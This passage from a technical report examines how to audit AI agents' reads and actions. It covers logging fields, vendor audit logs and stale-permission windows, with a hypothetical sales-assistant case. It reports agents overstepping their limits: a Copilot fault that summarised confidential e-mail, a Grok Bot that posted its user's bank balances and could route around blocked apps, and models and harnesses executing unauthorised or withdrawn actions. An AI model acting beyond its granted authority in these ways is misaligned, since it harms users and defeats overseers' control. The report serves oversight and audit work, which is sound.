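Several groups have published lists of fields for different purposes. Kekatos and colleagues chose twelve that a program would need in order to check rules about sequences of actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose eight, several of which contain multiple details. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum of seven in their IETF draft, which the working group now develops as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and *MCP* define field names for an open-source monitoring standard that many companies already use for other software.

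| Field | Kekatos and colleagues | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Kasselman and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Actor | Hashes of program and tools | Authenticated agent identifier | Agent identifier, name and version |
| For whom | No separate field | Requesting agent, for delegated tasks | User or system, when present | None |
| Grant and scope | None | Scope, for delegated tasks | None | None |
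| Arguments | Object and recipient | All, as proposed and as sent | None | Tool arguments |
| Target | Object | Sources consumed | Resource or tool | Retrieved documents; MCP resource address |
| Version of target | State before and after | Content hash | None | None |
| Policy version | None | Yes | None | None |
| Decision | None | Allow, deny or escalate, with the control that ruled | Yes | None |
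| Approval | Approval identifier | Approver, text shown and time | None | None |
| Time | Timestamp | Timestamp | Timestamp | Start and end of each operation |
| Result | State after | Return value, change or error | None | Tool result, or type of error |
| Correlation | Session identifier | Link to the requesting agent's entry | Transaction or request identifier | Conversation and call identifiers |

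The gaps partly reflect those purposes. Kekatos and colleagues leave out the access decision because their program itself determines whether an action broke a rule. An auditor using their list could find a breach but could not tell whether a control had approved it. Their list also includes two fields, for the source of a value and how far to trust it, that are relevant to tracing content after the agent has read it.

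Of the four, only the IETF draft requires an entry when someone withdraws access, including the cause. That would capture Maria's removal from the team. The draft is weaker on arguments. Zhao and colleagues, who read the version the working group adopted, point out that the minimum includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log could meet this minimum and contain the same entry for an e-mail to the law firm's outside counsel and an e-mail to a newspaper. They note that the security organisation OWASP does ask for such arguments in its guidance.

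OpenTelemetry has fields for a tool's name, arguments and result, but none for the grant, the access decision or the policy version. A standard retrieval entry should list at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, so it may lack the document's version. OpenTelemetry also has no field for candidate documents that were removed. A company can add its own fields, though other companies' tools may not recognise them.

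The default settings also need checking. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out the prompt and the model's output unless an operator switches them on. Greptime (2026), a database company, gives the same warning about OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's software. The conventions are still in development and have moved to a separate repository. Older add-ons keep using earlier field names unless the operator chooses otherwise, so an auditor comparing logs from two teams may find the same fact under two names. OpenTelemetry also allows operators to keep only a sample of their traces, which is reasonable for measuring speed, but a sampled log cannot support a claim about every read.

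None of the four lists requires the grant's identifier for every call, and none covers the revision of a team list or the files that a permission filter removed. A company could reasonably start from the IETF minimum, add OpenTelemetry's arguments and results, and then add these missing fields. Kekatos and colleagues argue that their twelve fields take little work to record, because the harness has all of them when it makes a call. The fields that only the drive or the decision point can supply will take more work.

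### A complete record, with three fields removed

The record of the 10:14 search combines entries from three writers. All the values are hypothetical, and the example assumes a drive that logs its permission filter.

| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | Run 4471, call 9 | All three |
| Agent | sales-assistant, version 3.2 | Harness |
| Principals | Maria Okafor, then sales-assistant | Harness and drive |
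| Grant and scope | g-2087, from the company's authorization server; `files.read` | Harness |
| Proposed call | 10:14:07.1; `drive_search`, query "Brandt prices" | Harness |
| Decision on the call | 10:14:07.2; allow, rule S-1: an agent may search the drive for its user | Policy decision point |
| Approval | Not required for searches | Policy decision point |
| Dispatched call | 10:14:07.3; same query, limited by the harness to documents and spreadsheets | Harness |
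| Candidates found | 5120 (version 7), 5133 (version 2), 6002 (version 1), 8841 (version 12), 8907 (version 3) | Drive |
| Permission version | Policy D-2, version 5; Heron team list, revision 118 | Drive |
| Candidates removed | 8841 and 8907; D-2, user not on the Heron team | Drive |
| Passages returned | 10:14:07.8; two from 5120, one from 5133, one from 6002, with a hash of each | Drive |
| Completed call | 10:14:07.9; success, four passages received | Harness |
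| Passages placed in the prompt | 10:14:08.2; both passages from 5120 | Harness |

The record contains both the decision point's "allow" for the search as a whole and the drive's decision on whether the search could return each file. An auditor who had only the first "allow" could easily take it as permission to read Heron.

If Maria's name is missing, the auditor can't tell whose team membership to check. The damage is limited here because this search returned nothing from Heron. But if another search under the same service account had returned a Heron passage, the auditor could not decide the claim about D-2, because returning that passage would have been proper for a colleague still on the team but a breach for Maria.

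If the list of removed candidates is missing instead, the auditor can still establish that the search returned no Heron files, and the search still complies with D-2. But the auditor can't tell whether the drive filtered out Heron files or the query didn't match any. The search therefore gives the company no evidence that the filter works, which it needs if it wants to rely on the filter for the next run.

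Without the version numbers, the auditor cannot establish what the assistant read. Suppose a colleague had pasted Heron prices into file 5120 on Monday, and somebody deleted them on Wednesday. An auditor who opens the file weeks later finds no prices and cannot tell what it contained on Tuesday at 10:14. The passage hashes would help only if the auditor already had a likely text to compare with them, because nobody can reconstruct a passage from its hash. With "version 7" in the record, the auditor can retrieve that version from the drive, if it is still stored there.

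## What mail, file, CRM and web services record themselves

The record of the 10:14 search depends on the drive logging its own permission filter. Commercial services usually log less, and their customers can rarely add fields, so Maria's company should find out before the run what its mail, file, CRM and web systems will record under its licences.

### Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 includes e-mail (Exchange), file storage (SharePoint and OneDrive) and Copilot, an assistant that can read both. Copilot adds an entry to the audit log when a user interacts with it, and the mail and file services add their own entries.

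According to Microsoft, a Copilot entry contains the user, the time, the application, and the files, e-mails and other items that Copilot accessed to produce its answer. For each item, the entry can hold an identifier, a name, a location, the type of access and whether the access succeeded. It can also hold the identifier of the item's sensitivity label, a marking such as "confidential" that restricts who may read the content or where it may go. If a policy blocked the item, the entry can include the policy's name and rules. For custom agents, the entry has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version.

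That is much of what an auditor needs to check policy D-2. But the common properties listed in Microsoft's documentation include neither the file's version nor a separate time for each item. One entry typically covers a prompt and its response. If an agent worked on a single prompt from 10:00 to 10:25, the entry might show that it read a Heron file but not whether it did so before or after 10:12.

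The Copilot entry also describes Copilot's own activity, so it is closer to an agent log than to an independent record. Until Microsoft fixed a fault in August 2025, Copilot could read some files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. The service that holds the content, rather than the assistant that requests it, should therefore write the record. The service should also record what its search index returns, because an assistant can receive a passage from the index without opening the file.

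Exchange records access to mail in an audit entry called MailItemsAccessed. Microsoft says the entry covers every mail protocol, including the REST interface an agent would normally use. It lists the identifier of each message a program opens individually. When desktop Outlook downloads a folder, however, the entry identifies only the folder, and Microsoft tells investigators of a break-in to assume the intruder has everything in it.

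An agent could also read so much mail that Exchange stops logging it. According to Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts*, if a mailbox produces more than 1,000 of these entries in less than 24 hours, Exchange stops writing them for the next 24 hours. One entry can cover several messages, so the limit may allow for far more than 1,000 reads, but an assistant told to go through ten years of correspondence might reach it in a morning. NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025), a guide from a security company, advises investigators to check for such a pause first, because an intruder could have read the whole mailbox during it. If Exchange's log was the only independent record, an auditor could neither confirm nor refute any claim about what mail an agent read during the pause.

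Both kinds of entry come with Audit Standard, the basic level of Microsoft's auditing service. Records of mailbox reads required the premium level until Microsoft's *MC711333* announced that standard users would get them too. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) reported their arrival that May and advised administrators to check their mailbox settings. Exchange writes these entries by default, but may not for mailboxes whose audit settings have been changed.

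Maria's company may have to pay more if its sales assistant comes from a supplier other than Microsoft. Microsoft charges by volume for interaction records from AI applications it did not make, and the log receives none of these records until the customer turns on that billing. More detailed monitoring of agents requires the Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 licence, according to Microsoft's *MC1280556*.

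Entries for mail, files and Teams typically become searchable 60 to 90 minutes after the event, though Microsoft doesn't guarantee a time and says other services may take longer. Audit Standard keeps entries for 180 days. Audit Premium keeps mail, file and sign-in entries for a year by default and everything else for 180 days, and customers can extend these periods to ten years. Copilot entries appear to be in the 180-day group, so a company could still have the file service's entry for a read after Copilot's has expired.

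Administrators can also generate a report of which agents accessed which SharePoint sites. Microsoft's *Monitor agent access to SharePoint and OneDrive* says the report covers at most the past 28 days, can be up to 48 hours late for large customers, and may not include every audit event. The report could help the company find an agent it had forgotten about, but it cannot support a claim about every read.

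Records of changes to the agents themselves can be harder to get. In tests described in Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), the log recorded administrators' changes to agents built with Copilot Studio, but not changes to Microsoft's ready-made agents, SharePoint agents or other companies' agents. An auditor may therefore know that an agent read a file, but not who made that agent available or when.

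### The confidential e-mail fault of 2026

In early 2026, several news sites correctly reported that Copilot had summarised e-mails labelled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery of the fault, number CW1226324, to 21 January. According to DIGIT, Microsoft said in a notice that Copilot Chat had summarised messages in users' drafts and sent folders, even where the customer had applied a label and a data loss prevention policy. Such a policy stops marked content from reaching certain people or programs.

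Microsoft attributed the fault to "a code issue" and sent a fix to enterprise customers worldwide. TechInformed found that the public notices did not say when the fault began or how many customers and e-mails were involved. TechRadar presumed that Copilot also had access to incoming messages quoted in the sent threads.

In a statement published in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, Microsoft said the user had written the emails that Copilot summarised. The user could therefore already open them, and an audit of the user's permissions alone would have found nothing wrong. The restriction that failed applied to the assistant, so OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, treats the summaries as unauthorised processing.

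An affected company could look for the fault in its own Copilot entries, using four of the documented fields:

| Field | Value that would point to the fault |
|---|---|
| `SensitivityLabelId` | The company's "confidential" label |
| `Action` | Read |
| `Status` | Success |
| `PolicyDetails` | Empty, although the policy should have blocked the item |

The identifier in the same entry would lead to the message, and counting the matches would give the company a figure for its own e-mails. Microsoft did not publish a figure for all customers. The search works only if Copilot recorded the label correctly even though it failed to apply the restriction. The auditor should compare the recorded label with the one on the stored message, and check that the label and the policy were already in place when Copilot read it. A mailbox entry containing only the message identifier would not have been enough,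 because it would look the same for a confidential message and an ordinary one.

### Google Workspace

Google records reads by its assistant, Gemini, in the logs of the services that hold the content. Google (2024) introduced an "item content accessed" event in the Drive log, recorded once for each file Gemini accesses to answer a request. Google (2025) added a "message content accessed" event for Gmail, which identifies the application as Gemini. An auditor can therefore separate these reads from the user's own.

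Gemini also has a usage log, which begins on 20 June 2025 and keeps up to 180 days of history, according to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*. The log records that a user did something with Gemini in a particular application. To find which files Gemini used for an answer, the auditor needs the Drive log, which normally goes back about six months.

The Drive entry identifies the file, but the auditor may have to look up its classification label, because not every edition of Workspace includes these labels. They are Google's counterpart to sensitivity labels. According to an announcement reproduced by Devicebase, a more recent change adds the owner of the file or other resource, which can be a person, a group, a shared drive or the whole organisation. This would help with a folder like Heron if the company kept it on a dedicated shared drive.

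Google (2025) offers the Gemini logs to customers whose edition includes Gemini or who have bought it as an add-on. Administrators can search different data depending on their edition, their privileges and the type of log, according to Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*. Events can take minutes to hours to appear, depending on the log.

Maria's assistant would reach Drive through Google's programming interface, like any other outside application. Google logs those requests separately from the two Gemini events, which would not cover the assistant because it is not Gemini. The company should check that the entries identify the assistant's application as well as Maria's account.

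### Salesforce

Salesforce, a widely used CRM, has an Event Monitoring service that records how people and programs use CRM data. The most useful entry for auditing an agent's reads is the API event, which Salesforce writes when a program queries the database. It can contain the query, the types of record involved, the IDs of the records returned, the user, and the connected application that made the request.

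These entries do not include a sensitivity label. Salesforce lets administrators classify fields, so a telephone number can be "internal" and a bank account number "restricted" in the same customer record. The auditor has to take the field names from the query and look up how the company had classified them at the time. A record identifier alone shows that the assistant opened the Brandt Clinics record, but not whether it read the agreed discount.

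Salesforce sells Event Monitoring separately or as part of Salesforce Shield, a package of security features. Salesforce can deliver API events almost immediately and store them for up to six months if an administrator has turned storage on. It also produces log files, which are normally available the next day and kept for 30 days as standard. Without an Event Monitoring licence, customers get only a few types of log file, kept for one day.

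Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, keeps its own audit trail of prompts, responses and safety check results. It stores the trail in Data 360 (formerly Data Cloud), Salesforce's data storage product, which the customer has to set up first. The trail can show why an agent ran a query, but it is recorded on the agent's side, so an auditor would use the API event, where there is one, to establish which records the database returned.

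The two main kinds of Agentforce agent also appear differently in the user field. An employee agent runs with the rights of the signed-in employee, while a customer service agent has its own user account. An auditor who relies on the user field alone could therefore attribute an employee agent's reads to the employee.

### The web

Maria's company is unlikely to obtain the websites' own logs, so it has to keep a record itself. It can send the assistant's web traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards requests and logs them. Entries are available almost at once, and the company decides how long to keep them.

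Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only forwards it can log the site's name, the time and the amount of data, but not which page was opened. The proxy can log the full address only if the company lets it decrypt the traffic, which also exposes passwords and personal messages to whoever runs the proxy. The full address does not record what the page contained that day, so the harness also has to save a copy or a hash of the page.

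The proxy may also record none of the agent's requests. xAI's *Use the computer and apps* describes an agent, Grok Bot, that runs on a computer in the supplier's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the laptop, so its requests to websites do not pass through the employer's office network. xAI also warns that when an administrator blocks a connected app, the agent can still open the same service's website in its browser. Blocking the website as well requires network controls that are available only to enterprise customers.

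Copilot entries contain the marker `BingWebSearch` when Copilot used the public web, but the marker alone does not identify the pages.

An auditor checking whether an agent respected a website's rules also needs a record of those rules. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts that automated visitors are asked to avoid but does not block access to them. The site's owner can change the file at any time, so the auditor needs the copy that the agent fetched and the time it was fetched. A refusal by the site, such as a login page or an "access denied" response, is stronger evidence of a restriction, and the harness should log that too.

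Some agents now sign each web request with a private key held by their operator, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does this using the HTTP Message Signatures standard. The signature lets the site distinguish the real agent from a program that merely uses its name. It normally identifies the operator, not the user, so the site could not tell Maria's visit from another user's.

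### The logs side by side

The table covers the standard entries as of December 2026. "Look up" means that the auditor has to get the label from another record.

| Log | Document | Label | User and agent | Delay | Kept for | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot interactions | Identifier and name | Yes | Both | Often an hour or more | 180 days | Audit Standard; volume charge for other companies' AI |
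| Exchange mailbox reads | Message, or only the folder for Outlook downloads | Look up | User; test whether the agent appears | Usually 60 to 90 minutes | 180 days, or one year with Premium | Audit Standard |
| Drive and Gmail reads by Gemini | File or message | Look up if missing | User, and Gemini as the application | Minutes to hours | About six months for Drive | Depends on the edition |
| Salesforce API events | Record identifiers and query | Look up, by field | User and connected application | Almost none; next day for files | Six months; 30 days for files | Shield or Event Monitoring |
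| Company web proxy | Site; page only after decryption | None | Often only a device or account | Almost none | Company's choice | Company's own product |

None of these standard entries includes the revision of the Heron team list, so the company would need the directory's history in every case.

### When the agent's actions carry the user's name

Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances*, reports that an agent used by Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, posted his personal bank balances and a detailed breakdown of his spending in his company's Slack channel for executives. Mac wrote that the agent, Grok Bot, had done so "As me."

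According to xAI's instructions, its Slack app posts as the user who connected it, in any channel where that user can post. All of a user's Bots can use every app the user connects, and they share one cloud computer, including its files and signed-in browser sessions. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to this shared computer.

Each access check could have succeeded, because Mac was entitled to see his own balance and to post in the channel. A service log that recorded only his account would show an ordinary message from Mac, with no way to tell whether he or one of his Bots had written it, or which Bot. The supplier's log might identify the author, but Mac's company would have to ask for it and trust it.

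An agent's reads look like the user's own when it connects through the user's account. When Maria connects an assistant to a drive, the drive receives a token issued for her account. It checks her rights, opens the file and logs the read under her name. If she is also working in the folder that morning, the log lists her reads and the assistant's together. The application's identifier would separate them, as long as the drive saves it and no other agent uses the same one.

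Microsoft distinguishes three ways for an agent to get access: on behalf of a user, as an application, or with a user identity of its own. If a log keeps only one name, it records Maria when the assistant gets access on her behalf, and the assistant in the other two cases. D-2 applies to an agent reading for an employee, so the auditor needs both names.

### Keeping both names

OAuth has a standard way to put both names in a token. Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), published in 2020, a program hands one token to the authorization server and receives another for a particular use. The new token can take one of two forms. With impersonation, it identifies only Maria, and the drive cannot tell the assistant from her. With delegation, it identifies Maria as the subject and the assistant as the party acting for her, in a field called `act`:

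```
{
  "sub": "maria.okafor",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
}
```

If the assistant passes the search to a research agent, the server can place one `act` inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "maria.okafor",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. Under the standard, services are to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information, and that information is useful to an auditor.

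The field is optional, so a company has to configure its authorization server to include it. The drive then has to copy the value into its log. If the drive checks the token but saves only `sub`, Maria again appears to have read the file herself.

Microsoft's logs can already record both an agent and the user it acts for. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber describes having an agent send an e-mail on his behalf in May 2026. Exchange's log entry contained the agent's identifier and his e-mail address in separate fields. It also contained a request identifier and a token identifier, which linked it to entries in two other Microsoft logs. Exchange had recorded an IP address belonging to Microsoft, but one of the other logs, which covers API requests, contained the address the request actually came from.

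No single field in these logs showed that the agent was acting for a person. Graeber inferred it from a combination of values in the sign-in log, after reproducing each type of agent sign-in to learn how they differed. His example is of sending an e-mail, so it does not show that every entry for a read will contain both names.

The alternative is to give the agent its own accounts in the systems it connects to. Anthropic does this with its Claude agent for Slack, so nobody can mistake the agent's actions for an employee's. In Mac's case, a separate Slack account might not have prevented the post, but colleagues would have known at once that an agent had written it. A separate account could also have kept the agent out of the executive channel until somebody invited it.

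A separate account also has a drawback. Tenable, a security company, points out that the Claude design ties access to the Slack channel, not to what the person making the request may access in the connected service. If an administrator attaches credentials to a public channel, anyone who joins can use them. If Maria's assistant were set up this way, her removal from the Heron team at 10:12 would not affect what she could access through it while she remained in the channel, and the drive's log would show a permitted read by the agent.

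Microsoft's on-behalf-of arrangement keeps the link to the user. According to Graeber, the agent gets only the access that its own permissions and the user's roles both allow.

A short test before the first real run would show what the company's logs contain. An employee opens a labelled file, waits a few minutes, asks the assistant to read the same file, and then asks it to read one that the employee is not allowed to open. If the first two entries are identical apart from the time, the log cannot show which reads were the agent's. If the third attempt leaves no entry, the company will need to get evidence of refusals from the decision point or the harness.

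## Showing that a permission change took effect during a run

An administrator removed Maria from the Heron team at 10:12. The team list records the removal, but it doesn't show that the change reached the assistant. The drive, its search index, the harness and the authorization server could each have kept using an older copy of Maria's permissions, so the auditor has to examine every use of the permission after 10:12.

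For each use, the records must show a grant that was in scope, unrevoked and valid at that instant. If a grant began at time *g*, somebody revoked it at *r*, and it would otherwise have expired at *e*, then a use at time *t* falls within its lifetime only if

*g* ≤ *t* < min(*r*, *e*).

The policy has to define *t*, because even a single read takes time. The drive might check Maria's membership at 10:11:59 and release the file at 10:12:01. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that a service should check authority and carry out the action in one indivisible step, so that authority can't be withdrawn in between. The paper deals with actions that change something, such as a software release, but a file read has the same gap between check and action. For D-2, the safest choice of *t* is the moment the drive releases the content.

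All these conditions must also hold for the same grant. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. A check for a live approval finds approval 3, and a check for an approval that matches version 8 finds approval 4. Both checks pass, yet no live approval covers version 8. A log with separate fields for "approval live" and "version current" would hide this problem, so each entry needs the identifier of the grant that met every condition.

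### Where an old permission can survive

| Place | How the old permission survives | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Services accept it until it expires, unless they check for revocation | Expiry time, and the time of the last revocation check |
| Search index | The index has its own copy of the permission lists | Revision of the copy used for each search |
| Cached result | The harness or the drive reuses an earlier answer | Time and permission revision of the original answer |
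| Pending approval | Somebody approved the action before the change, and it is still waiting | Revision behind the approval, and the time of execution |
| Resumed run | The harness restores a saved state and continues from it | Time of the save, and the result of any new check |

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to expire. They surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving this information than on governing it or giving it up.

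Short token lifetimes limit how long an old permission can last. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate signed token for each approved tool call. In its example policy for bank transfers, a token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A gateway checks the token's expiry, revocation and remaining calls when it is used. If one agent has delegated to another, the gateway rechecks the whole chain each time. The token also contains the identifier of the log record for the decision behind it, so an auditor could trace a read directly to the reason it was allowed. Even so, the gateway would accept a token issued at 10:11:50 until 10:12:20, unless removing Maria from the team also revoked the token.

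Search indexes can also lag behind a permission change. Many agents search a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) describes a test on one such database, Milvus Lite, in which the operator marked documents as hidden and immediately searched for them. Hidden documents still came back in about 29% to 48% of the searches when the filter ran inside the index, but in none when it ran on the results afterwards. The test concerned poisoned documents, not people's permissions, but an index that stores permissions as labels on its documents could have the same problem.

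The delay before a permission change reaches a search index may be very short. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports an average of 3.54 milliseconds between a change to a document's metadata and the matching update in a separate vector database, though the delay grew when there were many changes to write. An index that copies permission lists on a schedule can be minutes behind.

Pending approvals have caused security faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the product then did. In five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script; in the other twelve, nothing had. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common the fault is in other products.

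Runs that resume after a pause have a similar weakness. LangChain's approval feature pauses when the model requests a change, waits for a person's answer, and then runs the call without checking whether the approval still applies. Santos-Grueiro altered the circumstances during the pause in 23 runs, and LangChain applied all 28 waiting changes without authority. In matching runs, a check added just before the tool call refused all 28.

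### Putting permissions and content in one order

The machines in a large system can't share one clock or receive every permission change at once, so clock times can't be relied on to show whether a read came before or after a change. Google had to solve this problem for Drive, Photos and YouTube. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for these services, with copies in dozens of places around the world.

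Pang and colleagues describe the "new enemy" problem, in which a server using outdated permissions can expose new material to someone who has lost access. In one example, Alice removes Bob from a document's permission list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If the server that handles Bob's next request still has the old list, Bob can read what Charlie added. In another example, Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into it. If a server processes the move but misses the earlier removal, Bob can open the new documents.

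Zanzibar prevents it by putting permission changes and content changes in a common order. Every permission change gets a timestamp, and if one change led to another, the earlier one always has the lower timestamp. When someone edits a document, the application asks Zanzibar for a zookie, a small token that contains a timestamp later than every permission change so far. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the document. When Bob tries to read that version, the application sends the zookie along with its question, and Zanzibar has to answer from permissions at least that recent. If *T*c is the timestamp stored with the content and *T* is the timestamp of the permissions used for the check, the rule is

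*T* ≥ *T*c.

Bob's removal came before Charlie's edit, so any check that follows the rule takes the removal into account.

This rule protects new content, but it doesn't force every check to use the latest permissions. Suppose somebody last edited Heron file 8841 on Monday. A few seconds after 10:12 on Tuesday, a check could satisfy Monday's zookie with permissions from just before 10:12 and let the assistant read the file. Google accepts this because fetching the latest permissions can require a slow exchange between distant data centres. In a week of measurements, checks that could use permissions more than ten seconds old outnumbered those that needed fresher ones by roughly 100 to 1.

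An application can request a stricter check by sending the zookie that Zanzibar returned when the administrator removed Maria. The check must then reflect her removal. Under D-2, membership ends when the team list records the removal, so a company using a system like Zanzibar would need either this stricter check for Heron or a tolerance of, say, ten seconds written into the policy before the run.

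Pang and colleagues apply the same order to caches and indexes. Zanzibar stores a timestamp with each cached answer and does not reuse the answer for permissions from a different moment. An application that keeps its own index can subscribe to a feed that delivers permission changes in order, with a marker showing how far the index has got. If the index logged that marker with every search, an auditor would know which changes the index had received at the time of each search.

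Maria's company probably keeps its directory, drive and mail in separate systems with no common timestamps. The nearest substitute is to record the team list's revision number in the log entry for each access decision. Suppose the drive's clock is 40 seconds slow, so it logs a 10:12:30 decision as 10:11:50. If the entry contains revision 118, which the directory created when it removed Maria, the auditor still knows that the check included her removal. Revision 117 is harder to interpret, because the drive would also have used it for a permitted read just before the removal. The auditor then needs the times and an upper limit on how far the clocks could differ.

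### The withdrawal, minute by minute

The following timeline is hypothetical. It differs from the earlier record of the 10:14 search because here the drive's search index keeps its own copy of the team list and refreshes it every ten minutes. The company also has a second policy, E-3, under which an agent may e-mail a Heron file for an employee only if that employee is on the Heron team when the mail gateway accepts the message. The team history is complete and shows that nobody added Maria back to the team.

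| Time | Event | Verdict | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:00 | The directory removes Maria and creates revision 118 | No action by the agent; her access ends | Time of revision 118 |
| 10:14:20 | A search returns a passage from Heron file 8841 | Breach of D-2 | Passages returned |
| 10:15:05 | The assistant asks for the whole file, and the drive refuses | Complies with D-2 | Result: no content |
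| 10:20:00 | The index loads revision 118 | No action by the agent; the index is now current | Revision loaded |
| 10:22:30 | The gateway accepts an e-mail to Brandt Clinics with file 8841 attached | Breach of E-3 | Time of acceptance |

The search is a breach because it returned text from the file. The index's entry for the search contains revision 117, which shows that the breach happened because the index was still using the list from before Maria's removal.

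The drive used the current list when it refused the assistant's attempt to open the file at 10:15:05, but its index had released part of the same file 45 seconds earlier. An auditor who looked only at attempts to open files would miss that release and could easily conclude that the withdrawal had worked. The index was out of date for eight minutes, so the auditor should also check every other search in that period on behalf of anyone who had lost access.

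Maria had approved the e-mail at 10:10, when she was still on the team, and the harness held it in a queue. The assistant had properly fetched the attached copy at 10:06. E-3 depends only on whether Maria was on the team when the gateway accepted the message. If the log contained the approval but not the gateway's entry, the auditor could not determine whether the e-mail broke E-3.

Revoking the assistant's token at 10:12 might not have stopped this e-mail. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. If the harness had given the message to the mail system at 10:11 for later delivery, somebody would have had to cancel it there.

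Telling the assistant about the removal might have helped, depending on the model. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed halfway through. The models' instructions allowed them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model did 36 such runs in each test condition. Without a notice that something had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the service included a notice in its reply, these figures fell to one and zero. Gemma 4, a smaller model, made an unauthorised change in 34 runs without a notice and 10 with one.

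A status tool that the models could query was less reliable. GPT checked it after the change in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet checked it in 12 runs and made 22. A notice cannot help if the permission ends after the model's last turn, as in the LangChain runs. A log entry showing that the company notified the assistant is therefore no evidence that the assistant stopped, so the service has to make the final check.

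### When an approval or refusal does not reach the action

An agent's action can also fail to follow the decision a person made in the approval window. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested for this by running each case twice from the same starting point, once with Approve and once with Reject, and then checking the actual effects, such as cancelled orders and bank transfers. Both runs are necessary because an agent that never acted would pass every Reject test, and one that always acted would pass every Approve test.

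GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were each tested on 100 retail cases, including order cancellations and address changes. None of the 300 Reject runs produced a denied effect. Of the 300 Approve runs, seven left approved work unfinished, four with GPT and three with Claude. In one, GPT cancelled the first of two approved orders and asked again about the second. In another, GPT found a price difference and asked the user to confirm, which was arguably right.

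Deng and colleagues then ran 3,300 more cases with approvals only, and 68 of them (about 2%) remained unfinished. Restating exactly what the user had approved raised GPT's completions on one set of tasks from 142 to 150 out of 150. The improvement came from only three tasks, so it may have been due to chance.

The harnesses lost many more approved effects. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, can pause a run for approval at a point where parallel branches meet. When the run resumed, CrewAI recorded the approval but sometimes never scheduled the approved step. It lost 336 of 672 approved effects, though it correctly blocked the effect in all 672 runs where approval was rejected. A repaired copy completed all 672 approvals.

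Google's Agent Development Kit had a smaller fault of the same kind. When a user approved two cancellations in one combined reply, the kit carried out only one of them, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.

Agno, another toolkit, carried out actions after the user had withdrawn approval, which is closer to Maria's case. In a simulated bank, the user approved a transfer, then withdrew that approval while the run was paused and approved a different transfer. Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the user's new message. This happened in all four relevant runs with each of the three models.

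In another Agno test, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. A separate payment then changed the balance so that the transfer would break the condition. Agno made the transfer anyway, again in all four runs with each model. Deng and colleagues had to adapt these tests for two of the models, so the results can't be used to compare the models.

In the first Agno test, the user withdrew approval in the conversation, but the stored approval still contained the old decision. A log of the conversation would therefore make it look as if the user had stopped the transfer. The auditor needs the version of the decision the harness used when it sent the call.

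Some companies put the model inside a workflow, a fixed sequence of steps that includes a human approval. Deng and colleagues selected 100 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, of which 59 gave a usable comparison. Choosing Reject prevented the protected action in 55 of these, but the action went ahead in the other four. Three never checked the person's answer before sending a reply to a customer, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". All four would pass an audit that only checked whether the workflow contained an approval step.

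Deng and colleagues find the cause of a failure by comparing the person's decision, the model's call, the dispatched request and the final effect, and looking for the first mismatch. If the model never produced an approved call, the problem lies in how the model interpreted the decision or kept track of the remaining work. If the harness lost the call or sent an outdated one, that points to scheduling or the stored decision. If the action took effect after the person chose Reject, the workflow did not act on the answer. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose faults, and many runs repeated the same underlying task, so their percentages do not estimate how often companies have these problems.

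### Why one approval can run twice

Suppose a user confirms a single transfer of $500. The authorization system issues a single-use token and the bank makes the transfer, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent doesn't know whether the transfer went through, so it asks again. The system issues a new single-use token for the approved action, and the bank transfers another $500, even though each token was used only once.

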